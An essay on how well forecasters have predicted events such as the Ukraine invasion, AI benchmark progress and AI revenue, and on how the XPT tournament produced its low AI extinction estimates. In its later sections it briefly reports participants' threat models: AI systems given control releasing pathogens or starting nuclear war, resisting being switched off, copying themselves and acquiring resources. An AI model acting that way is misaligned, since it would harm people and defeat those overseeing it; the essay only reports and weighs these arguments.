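Skilled forecasters may have been more cautious than the rest. Metaculus publishes both the median forecast of its users and a combined forecast that gives more weight to people with good records. Around 18 February, when President Biden said he was convinced that Russia had decided to attack, the median chance of an invasion was 79% and the weighted forecast was 65%, according to *900 forecasters on whether Russia will invade Ukraine* (2022). This fits the superforecasters' lean towards the status quo, but the evidence comes from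 a single question.

Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster, told 80,000 Hours that in January he had thought an invasion of Ukraine made no sense and so probably would not happen. He now considers this "mirror imaging", the assumption that other people see a situation as you do. He changed his mind in February, when Russia was moving blood supplies and changing its rules on conscripts.

*Utility-based predictions of military escalation* (Driedger and Polianskii, 2023) reviews what prominent regional experts published before the invasion. Most had argued that an all-out attack was improbable because it would do Russia too much harm. They were right about the harm, but underestimated how much risk the Russian leadership would accept and how badly it would misjudge Ukraine and the West. Driedger and Polianskii had made the same mistake.

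*TRIP Snap Poll 16 Report* (Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues, 2022) describes a broader poll, which gives a better impression of the profession. Between 16 December and 31 January, the researchers asked US scholars of international relations whether Russia would use force against Ukraine's military, or in parts of Ukraine where it was not already operating, within a year. Of the 378 who answered, 56% said yes, 20% said no and the rest did not know. According to Marginal Revolution, 60% of regional specialists said yes. A small operation would have counted, so the poll does not show how many expected a full-scale war. The 56% is also not a probability, since every scholar might have said yes if they had all thought the chance was 55%.

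US officials predicted early that Russia would attack, doing better than both the platforms and the published experts, but they did worse on what would happen next. De Neufville mentions a reported US government estimate that Kyiv would fall within four days, which was badly wrong. *The Russia-Ukraine War*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls analysts' judgments of the two armies "wildly at variance with reality".

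### Dramatic changes that people feared

Once the war began, forecasters expected several dramatic changes that did not happen. The next table shows probabilities that Astral Codex Ten collected in the first days of the war. All are from Metaculus except the one on Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, which is from the betting market Polymarket.

| Possible change | Probability, late February 2022 | Did it happen? |
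|---|---|---|
| Kyiv falls by 1 April | 69% | No |
| Three of six big Ukrainian cities fall by 1 June | 71% | No |
| Zelensky is no longer president on 22 April | 58% | No |
| Putin is no longer president in February 2023 | 29% | No |
| Russia invades another country in 2022 | 12% | No |

Forecasters put the probability that Kyiv would fall as high as 90% on the first day of the invasion. It dropped to 14% by mid-March, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022), and to 2% a week later. Forecasters also gave a 20% chance that Russia would formally declare war by 9 May (Metaculus), but neither event happened.

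The table shows one large misjudgment, about the strength of the two armies, and little evidence of a general bias toward overpredicting change. Its five probabilities add up to 239%, so forecasters expected about 2.4 of these changes, and none happened. If the events were independent, the chance of that would be only about 2%, which would be strong evidence of overprediction. But the first three all depended on how well the Russian army fought, and if those three were certain to happen or fail together, the chance that none of the five happened would be about 18%.

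Fear of a Russian nuclear strike grew in the autumn of 2022, after Russian setbacks and threats from Putin. Superforecasters who contributed to *The Economist*'s preview of 2023 correctly expected no Russian nuclear detonation, no clash over Taiwan and no removal of Putin, according to Good Judgment's *Full Marks from The Economist*. Full marks show only that the forecasters were on the right side of 50%, so a 30% forecast of a detonation would have earned the same mark as a 1% forecast.

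*Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) reports that earlier that year the forecasting group Samotsvety had put the near-term risk of nuclear war at 24 micromorts, or a 24-in-a-million chance of death, per week. At that rate, a person's risk over a year would be about one in 800, so a year without nuclear war cannot show whether the estimate was too high.

Hendrix and colleagues asked about half of the scholars in their poll, chosen at random, about Taiwan instead of Ukraine, and 11% expected China to use force against the island within a year, which it did not do. In 2014, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci warned of Ebola by citing a US government projection that there could be a million cases by the end of the year. There were only about 30,000, as Slate Star Codex notes, though warnings like hers may have helped to contain the disease. She was also among the first to urge Americans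 to prepare for Covid-19. Whether people should trust alarming forecasts more or less would therefore seem to depend on which of the two years one looked at.

### Why famous surprises are a biased sample

Other events also surprised forecasters. Superforecasters gave Brexit a 23% chance shortly before the vote, and the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 29% chance in 2016. Until a week before Kabul fell to the Taliban in August 2021, Metaculus put the chance of this happening by 2026 at 60%, according to Hanania's *Lessons from Forecasting the Ukraine War*. Forecasters correctly considered the city's fall more likely than not, but they didn't anticipate how soon it would happen.

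Such a list includes only changes that happened, so it cannot show underprediction. Even perfect forecasters would have one. If 20 independent events each deserve a 3% chance, the chance that at least one happens is

1 − 0.97²⁰ = 46%

If 100 independent events each have a 3% chance of happening, there is a 95% chance that at least one will happen, and on average three will. Superforecasters answer hundreds of questions a year, so events they rated at 3% should happen regularly. If such events never happened, the 3% forecasts would be too high.

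A failed forecast is stronger evidence that a forecaster underpredicts rare events if a critic picked it at random than if she searched for a failure. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that events he rates at 3% happen 3% of the time, and a 20% chance that they happen 10% of the time. If she picks one of these events at random and it happened, then by Bayes' theorem she should raise the chance that his forecasts are too low from 20% to 45%. But suppose she searches 100 independent forecasts of 3% for an event that happened. She would find at least one 95% of the time if he is well calibrated, and almost always if he is not, so finding one should raise her estimate only from 20% to 21%.

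The Covid-19 forecast falls between these two cases. The epidemic was clearly important in February 2020, so critics did not have to search through hundreds of obscure questions to find a forecast about it. But few people would still be discussing the 3% forecast if the count had stopped at 90,000.

Low forecasts attract much less attention when the event doesn't happen. In mid-October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that Russia would have "significantly expanded" the territory it controlled in Ukraine by 1 January 2026. Russian forces made no breakthrough in the remaining weeks. Any fair record of how people judge dramatic change should include this forecast as well as the 3%, but a list of surprises would never include it. On its own, the forecast is weak evidence of accuracy, since a forecaster who had said 5% would have looked almost as good.

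A fair sample would include every question, however dull the outcome, from a set that researchers had chosen before anyone knew the answers, preferably by a rule and not by what was in the news. It would also take each forecast at a set time after the question opened. Final forecasts are useless for this purpose because many questions stay open until the answer is known. Good Judgment Open lists a final forecast of 100% for more than 200,000 Covid cases. It also lists 100% for a question about the full-scale invasion, in which the user Nick-Nolan (2021) asked whether NATO or one of its members would accuse Russia of invading. The RAND Forecasting Initiative lists 89% for its own question about the invasion, but it resolved that question four days after the invasion began.

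Researchers would also have to count separate events rather than questions, because forecasts of Covid cases, Covid deaths and a recession all depended on the same virus.

Researchers would need a large sample to test whether events that forecasters rate at 3% really happen 6% of the time. With 300 independent events, they would expect nine to happen if the forecasts are right and 18 if the true rate is twice as high. If they called the forecasts too low whenever 15 or more happened, they would wrongly fault accurate forecasters about 4% of the time and detect forecasts that were half the true rate about 80% of the time. Even the Good Judgment Project tournament doesn't provide a large enough sample, because few of its questions deserved a 3% forecast from the start.

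## Forecasts of AI progress made in 2022 and later

The XPT comes closer to a fair sample than any list of famous surprises, because its organisers wrote the questions in 2022, before anyone knew the answers. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Those 38 concerned AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares the answers with the predictions of the tournament's 169 superforecasters and experts.

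### Too little progress in AI, too much in climate technology

Participants underestimated how well AI would do on four tests. MATH contains problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and QuALITY has multiple-choice questions about long passages. The fourth test was the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to these results.

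| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| IMO gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Researchers calculated these probabilities from forecasters' answers. For a test score, a forecaster gives a range of values, which researchers use to estimate how likely she thought a score at least as high as the actual one was. Suppose she gives AI a 25% chance of scoring at least 70% and a 5% chance of scoring at least 85%. If AI then scores 80%, a straight line between her two answers puts the chance of a score at least that high at about 12%. For the IMO, forecasters gave years instead of scores, and the probability is the chance that AI would win gold by 2025.

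A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 50% on this measure, because half of all results should fall above the middle of her range and half below. The superforecasters' 9.7% and the experts' 24.6% are both far too low by that standard.

Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

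Superforecasters expected less change than experts on all six questions, which made them less accurate about AI and more accurate about climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public, which would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

Individual forecasters nevertheless failed to beat either the no-change benchmark or a rule that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The median of participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change benchmark, but none that they beat the trend rule.

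### Four questions with much the same cause

The strength of this evidence depends on how closely the four AI results are related. If they were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would find all four in the top 20.1% of her range about once in 600 times (0.201⁴). If one cause moved all four together, so that they were always equally surprising, this would happen about once in five times.

They are probably closely related. The same few companies produced the results with the same kind of system, the large language model. ChatGPT appeared a month after the tournament ended and set off a surge of investment that helped AI on every test. If each pair of results has a correlation of ρ, then n results tell us about as much about the average error as

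n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With four results and a correlation of 0.7, that is 1.3.

The 2.3% forecast on the IMO question is weaker evidence than it appears. Forecasters were asked for the year of AI's first gold medal, so if AI had failed in summer 2025, the question would have stayed open and not been scored. Without this question, the superforecasters' average rises to 12.2% and the experts' to 30%.

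Luck also affected when AI won gold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the winning systems solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder. A less favourable set of problems might have delayed the medal by a year. But AI was solving open research problems by 2026, so luck explains only a small part of the error.

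Forecasters have done better on some of the same tests. *AI forecasting two years in* scored predictions of the best MATH and MMLU results by June 2023. It concluded that experts' formal forecasts deserve more trust than their informal statements, and that a little training and the right incentives could make them accurate. The XPT results show that forecasters underestimated how much language models would improve between 2022 and 2025, but four related questions can't show whether they would keep doing so after seeing that progress.

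### Forecasts made in 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of the year. The 421 respondents followed AI closely, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The table gives their median forecasts, which come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
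|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
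| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasts show no consistent bias. Respondents were almost exactly right on two tests, too low on two and too high on one. They badly underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern by a factor of about three. Some also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On average, about 77% of these ranges contained it, but the share varied from 58% for revenue to 87% for SWE-Bench Verified.

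Forecasts of FrontierMath scores also show that a single surprise can lead forecasters to overcorrect. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, compared with the previous record of 2%. The median forecast was too low before the announcement and slightly too high after it.

A more carefully chosen panel did worse. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a series of surveys about AI that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025, with AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public as respondents. The experts typically spent 44 minutes on each survey. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares some of the panel's forecasts with events up to October 2026. Todd is a panel member who expected faster progress than most of the others, but he was also too cautious.

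In 2025, he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average. AI reached 53% a year before that. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

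Todd made his comparison before many of the deadlines had passed, and comparing early makes forecasters look more cautious than they were. His own revenue forecast of $225 billion may still prove too high. But the timing can't explain errors as large as those on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, where AI passed his forecasts a year before the deadline.

Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems a foundation selected in 2000, in about 2054. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the panel's experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving one of the seven, or substantially helping to, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Superforecasters largely agreed. Todd reports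 that AI seems to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

Many of the forecasters with low estimates used a base rate. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years, or about 0.04 a year. If that rate continued, the chance of another solution would be about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030. The experts' medians were almost the same, as if they expected the historical rate to continue with AI contributing to every solution. But the base rate came from a period when AI could contribute almost nothing, so it was a poor guide to what better AI could do.

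Some of the low forecasts may have been reasonable judgments about how long the prize process would take, rather than about how good AI would be at mathematics. The prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, and several forecasters thought this made the dates of 2027 and 2030 nearly impossible whatever AI achieved.

### Economic and social effects

People have more often overestimated how soon AI would affect jobs and everyday life. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known public predictions, of which five had been settled by September 2026. Only one came true, a prediction of an IMO gold medal by 2025. The other four expected too much too soon:

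- In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. The number of US radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023.
- Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
- Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.
- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

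This list is biased in the opposite direction from a list of famous surprises. It collects the "loudest" predictions, and people who make bold claims about the near future are likely to expect events too soon. The errors may also be small. Todd estimates that developments AI company leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

Forecasters who gave careful estimates were less prone to this mistake. Most correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by 2026. The panel underestimated adoption, expecting AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was 5.7%. An analysis for Open Philanthropy of a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes found that forecasters underestimated progress on tests of AI but overestimated growth in computing power and in numbers of research papers, and, to a lesser extent, economic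 indicators.

The contrast resembles the one between border changes, which can happen in many ways, and nuclear proliferation, which requires several conditions at once. A record test score can come from any laboratory, through more computing power, better data or a new training method. But AI can replace a profession only if it can do most of the work, employers trust it and the law allows it. Revenue doesn't fit this explanation well. It depends on customers as well as technology, yet almost everyone underestimated it.

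The longer-term economic forecasts will be hard to check. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public about the US economy. The median forecast in every group was annual growth of 2.5%, compared with a typical medium-term forecast of 2.0% from government agencies and private forecasters. If growth varies by about two percentage points from year to year, reliably telling an average of 2.5% from one of 2.0% would take about 64 years of data.

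A Forecasting Research Institute post reports that economists gave an average probability of 14% to rapid AI progress by 2030. Even if that happened, the median economist expected economic growth of only 3.5% a year.

### When "no change" means that the trend continues

Predicting no change works well when the status quo is stable, as with a government in office. AI capabilities have been improving for years, so a forecaster who expects the future to resemble the past should expect them to keep improving. If she predicts that they will stay at their present level, she is predicting that the trend will stop.

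This error grows with time. If a quantity multiplies by g each year, a forecast that it will stay at its present level will be too low by a factor of gⁿ after n years. If it triples each year, the forecast will be too low by a factor of 3 after one year and 27 after three.

Epoch AI puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many respondents extended the trend and assumed that AI companies' revenue would double or triple by the end of 2025, which gives at most $19.2 billion. The actual figure, including xAI, was $30.4 billion. These forecasts were too low because growth had accelerated, but they were much closer than a no-change forecast of $6.4 billion.

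Forecasters can also go wrong by extending a trend in percentage points when progress is closer to multiplicative. Todd says he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. If a score doubled from 5% to 10% last year, adding another five points gives a forecast of 15% for this year, but another doubling gives 20%.

But trends do end, and a test score can't go above 100%. Some respondents to the 2025 survey expected SWE-Bench Verified scores to keep climbing quickly to about 90%, but progress slowed and the best system reached only 81%.

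A forecaster must also choose which part of the past to extend. Metaculus compares a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs with a team of professional forecasters, on a scale where zero means they did equally well. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the AI team scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 and −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. A forecaster who extended that trend would have expected the professionals' lead to grow. Instead, the AI team's score improved to −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer, which is too close to zero to show that the professionals were better.

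In early 2025, it was unclear whether AI's faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a midpoint between the old trend and the new one. That was reasonable, but the faster trend continued and these forecasts were too low.

### Have forecasters caught up?

By spring 2026, superforecasters had become less cautious in their forecasts of AI's importance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May that repeated a 2025 question about how important AI would be by 2040. The question used a ten-level scale with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06, closing about half of the gap between the two groups.

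The survey also asked about a measure from the research organisation METR, which tracks the length of software tasks that AI can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best system could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was most of the increase that forecasters expected by the end of the year.

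The experts' longer-term forecasts implied a sharp slowdown. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year implies a doubling about every seven months. But the median expert gave an even chance that AI would reach eight hours by 2030, and getting there from 3.4 hours by the middle of that year would take a doubling only about every 34 months. The median superforecaster said 2028, which implies a doubling about every 15 months. Progress may well slow down, and different people's medians need not form a consistent path, but neither group simply extended the current trend.

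Both groups still expected broadly human-level AI to take decades. The survey asked when most panel members would agree that AI could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it did, a 50% chance of happening by 2050, which implies about a 40% chance by 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

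Two of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, gave much earlier dates for AGI. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that they moved their estimates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Todd reports that events have moved at 70 to 90% of the pace in their scenario. The scenario therefore overpredicted the overall speed of AI progress, but it too underpredicted revenue. It gave the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

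### Short-run accuracy and views on risk

The Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant correlation between XPT participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate on the AI tests as those who expected them later. If the people who forecast AI progress well had also agreed about its long-term dangers, their record would have been a reason to trust their estimates of risk.

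The XPT would have had trouble detecting a modest link between skill and estimates of risk, because 38 questions, many of them related, measure skill only roughly. If the true correlation were 0.3, but skill accounted for only a quarter of the variation in scores, the observed correlation would be about 0.15 (0.3 × √0.25). With 169 participants, chance alone often produces correlations nearly that large. The result does rule out a strong link, unless the scores measured skill even less accurately than this example assumes.

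Forecasts of AI progress may also have little to do with estimates of extinction risk. Two people can agree about AI systems' test scores next year and disagree about whether companies will be able to control much more capable systems. So neither the superforecasters' low forecasts of AI progress nor their good overall record can show whether their estimate of extinction risk is too low.

More XPT questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on the dangers of advanced AI, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by nine to one if he does, but the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.09 to 1, if he doesn't.

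## How the estimates of AI extinction below 1% were made

The XPT's organisers wanted to collect careful estimates of several global dangers and to see whether people who disagreed about them could persuade each other. From June to October 2022, the superforecasters and experts forecast the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other sources. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the economist who led the work.

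Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their answers. Next, the organisers merged these into mixed teams. Finally, each team saw the forecasts of other teams and could revise again. Everyone answered the questions about catastrophe and extinction, plus a random selection of 45 shorter-term questions. AI extinction meant that AI had reduced the human population to below 5,000.

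The experts were volunteers, not a random sample of their professions. About 500 people applied, and research assistants chose those with the most relevant experience, including 32 AI specialists. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement has long treated AI as a major danger. Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy to take part. Three superforecasters told him they weren't interested because they thought the experts were wrong.

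### Paying for answers that nobody can check

The organisers set money aside to reward accurate short-term forecasts in 2024 and 2030. They also gave cash prizes for the explanations that teammates found most useful. But a small payment in 2100 would motivate nobody, so they did not pay participants for their own estimates on the long-term questions. Instead, they paid them for correctly predicting what superforecasters and experts would say. The 0.38% is the median of the superforecasters' own, unpaid estimates.

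Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, had proposed this kind of payment for questions that have no checkable answer. The organisers split skilled forecasters into two groups, and a forecaster's prize shrinks as the squared distance between her answer and the other group's median grows. If she expects the other group to research the question well, she has an incentive to do the same.

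The weakness is that people might instead agree on an answer that takes no work. Suppose three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and each wins a prize only if all three answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, or all say 500 million after careful modelling, and in either case nobody would gain by changing only her own answer. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does careful work, the other two must do the same to match her answer. This solution assumes that careful work leads everyone to the same answer, which is doubtful for AI extinction because the XPT's participants still disagreed about it after months of work.

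Reciprocal scoring can also reward people for hiding what they think. A forecaster who believes the risk is 10%, but expects superforecasters to say 0.5%, would expect to score best by answering 0.5%. Scoring by squared distance, as the Brier score does, also hardly distinguishes between tiny probabilities.

The method has nevertheless done well in a test on short-term questions. The researchers randomly divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups. One group was paid for accuracy, another was paid for predicting superforecasters' answers, and the third had no incentive. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unpaid group. Nobody can yet run the same test on forecasts for 2100.

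According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the XPT participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. This is weak evidence that the low estimates are right. People often assume that others think as they do, so anyone with a typical opinion has an advantage at this task. The published paper on the tournament, by Karger and colleagues, reports that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. Also, superforecasters did better than experts only when predicting the answers of other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known.

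### What 0.38% means

The median superforecaster put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and a quarter of superforecasters put it at 1% or more. The median AI expert said 3%. The middle half of the AI experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%, so at least a quarter of them gave a lower figure than the median superforecaster.

If the risk is the same in each of the 78 years from 2023 to 2100, 0.38% corresponds to an annual risk of

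1 − (1 − 0.0038)^(1/78) ≈ 0.005%

or about 1 in 20,000. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* makes a similar conversion for the tournament's forecasts and gets a geometric mean of about 1 in 18,000, leaving out answers of zero. In a world of eight billion people, an annual risk of 1 in 20,000 means an average of 400,000 expected deaths a year. A forecast of 0.38% is low compared with the experts' 3%, but it does not mean that the danger is negligible.

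Participants thought the annual risk would change over time. The next table shows their median estimates for three deadlines, with the annual risk that each implies for the years since the previous deadline.

| Deadline | Superforecasters | Implied annual risk | AI experts | Implied annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 1 in 8 million | 0.02% | 1 in 40,000 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1 in 67,000 | 1.1% | 1 in 1,800 |
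| 2100 | 0.38% | 1 in 14,000 | 3% | 1 in 2,600 |

Superforecasters placed more than 90% of the risk after 2050, compared with a little over 60% for the experts. The two groups' estimates differed by a factor of 200 for 2030 but only eight for 2100.

The median estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 were about 2% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts. Both groups therefore thought AI was several times more likely to kill a tenth of humanity than to kill nearly everyone.

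### The arguments on each side

The superforecasters expected AI to keep advancing. Their median date for an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, was 2060, compared with 2046 for the experts. The groups disagreed more about how such systems would affect the economy. Experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2 or 3%.

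Each team wrote a summary of its members' arguments. The less worried participants thought current methods might stop improving, and pointed out that AI enthusiasts had often been wrong. They expected governments to regulate dangerous systems and people to refuse to hand over control of anything critical. Many also thought it would be extremely hard to kill almost everyone. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that about 10,000 belong to uncontacted tribes. An AI that wanted to avoid being switched off would have little reason to hunt them down.

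The more worried participants expected rapid progress to continue and thought it would be hard to give AI systems goals compatible with human welfare. They argued that companies and armies would hand control to these systems because they would be much more efficient. A system in control might then release an engineered pathogen or help start a nuclear war, and people might get only a few chances to correct its goals.

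The groups seem to disagree mainly about whether AI will cause a catastrophe at all, and much less about whether a catastrophe would kill everyone. If each group's medians were one person's views, the superforecaster would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2.13% and the expert at 12%, which differ by a factor of 5.6. The superforecaster would think that 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction (0.38/2.13), and the expert 25% (3/12), which differ by a factor of only 1.4.

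Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive don't explain much of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts either. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace human labour or had transformed the world just as profoundly. Among those who responded, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 1% under this assumption, compared with 0.225% for AI extinction without it. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. The comparison is rough because the follow-up question didn't specify that AI had to cause the extinction.

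### Why debate changed few minds

Before seeing anyone else's forecasts, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at 0.5%, and the median AI expert put it at 6%. By the end of the tournament, the figures were 0.38% and 3%. The gap had roughly halved in percentage points, and the experts' estimate had gone from 12 times the superforecasters' to about eight times. Karger gives this change little weight because participants influenced each other, which makes the usual tests of statistical significance unreliable, and because news during the tournament may also have affected them.

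Some of the debates were poor. Karger recalls that some experts based their forecasts on the philosopher Toby Ord's published estimates of existential risk, and that superforecasters replied that these were just one man's opinion. A participant who commented on the Institute's announcement said that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. Another commenter said that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger considers this a serious problem for measuring changes of opinion, though not for the overall estimates.

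Karger and colleagues offer a psychological explanation in their published paper. People who weighed the evidence methodically should have moved towards each other after four months of discussion. But people may look mainly for evidence that supports what they already think, especially when no outcome will embarrass them soon. The participants most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. This pattern fits the explanation, but it would also fit a sincere belief that the danger will come later.

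The Institute then ran a smaller study with better conditions for debate. It brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. Over about eight weeks, they read background material, wrote to each other and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant about 30. At the start, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.1% and the concerned group's was 25%. The two sides came to understand each other's arguments but hardly changed their estimates.

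Participants also forecast dozens of events that could happen by 2030 and said how each would change their estimates. In expectation, the most informative question would close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap. For example, the sceptics said their estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if an independent body such as METR found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they gave such a finding only a 1% chance, so to be consistent they should lower their estimate only to 0.09% if there was no such finding. The study did not measure the combined effect of several surprises, which might be larger.

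The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of very bad outcomes from AI within the next 1,000 years, and the concerned group gave 40%. These outcomes included extinction, but also the loss of at least half of humanity along with a large fall in well-being, so the figures are not directly comparable with the estimates for 2100. Still, many of the sceptics seem to have thought that AI was dangerous but that the danger was far off.

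Karger attributes much of the remaining disagreement to broad views about how the world works. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from cases of sudden change, such as the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of other species. In the XPT, too, people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease. They may be too pessimistic in general, or they may be right that societies are fragile in ways that make every danger worse.

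### Odds instead of percentages

The Institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public and found that the wording of the question could greatly change their answers. In the standard percentage format, their median estimates for 2100 were 2% for AI extinction and 5% for extinction from any cause. The researchers then showed people the known probabilities of some unlikely events and asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000". The medians fell to 1 in 30 million and 1 in 15 million, about 600,000 and 750,000 times lower.

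This suggests that many people choose a number to express a feeling that something is unlikely. Karger mentions an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%. The much lower answers in the survey may not have been any more carefully considered. When the researchers removed the least likely examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number that was left.

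The answers in odds were probably too low. Experts and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004% (1 in 25,000) by 2100. If that is roughly right, the chance of extinction from all causes can't be 1 in 15 million, which is 600 times lower. The experiment shows that the public's 2% is unreliable, but not that the true figure is one in many millions.

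The same effect may have distorted the superforecasters' 0.38%, but it is uncertain by how much. An Institute employee commenting on its announcement expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, because most experts already had opinions about the risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that a smaller effect could still be huge. If the odds format lowered the superforecasters' answer 1,000-fold, for instance, 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000. As of September 2024, the Institute had not run the experiment on superforecasters or experts.

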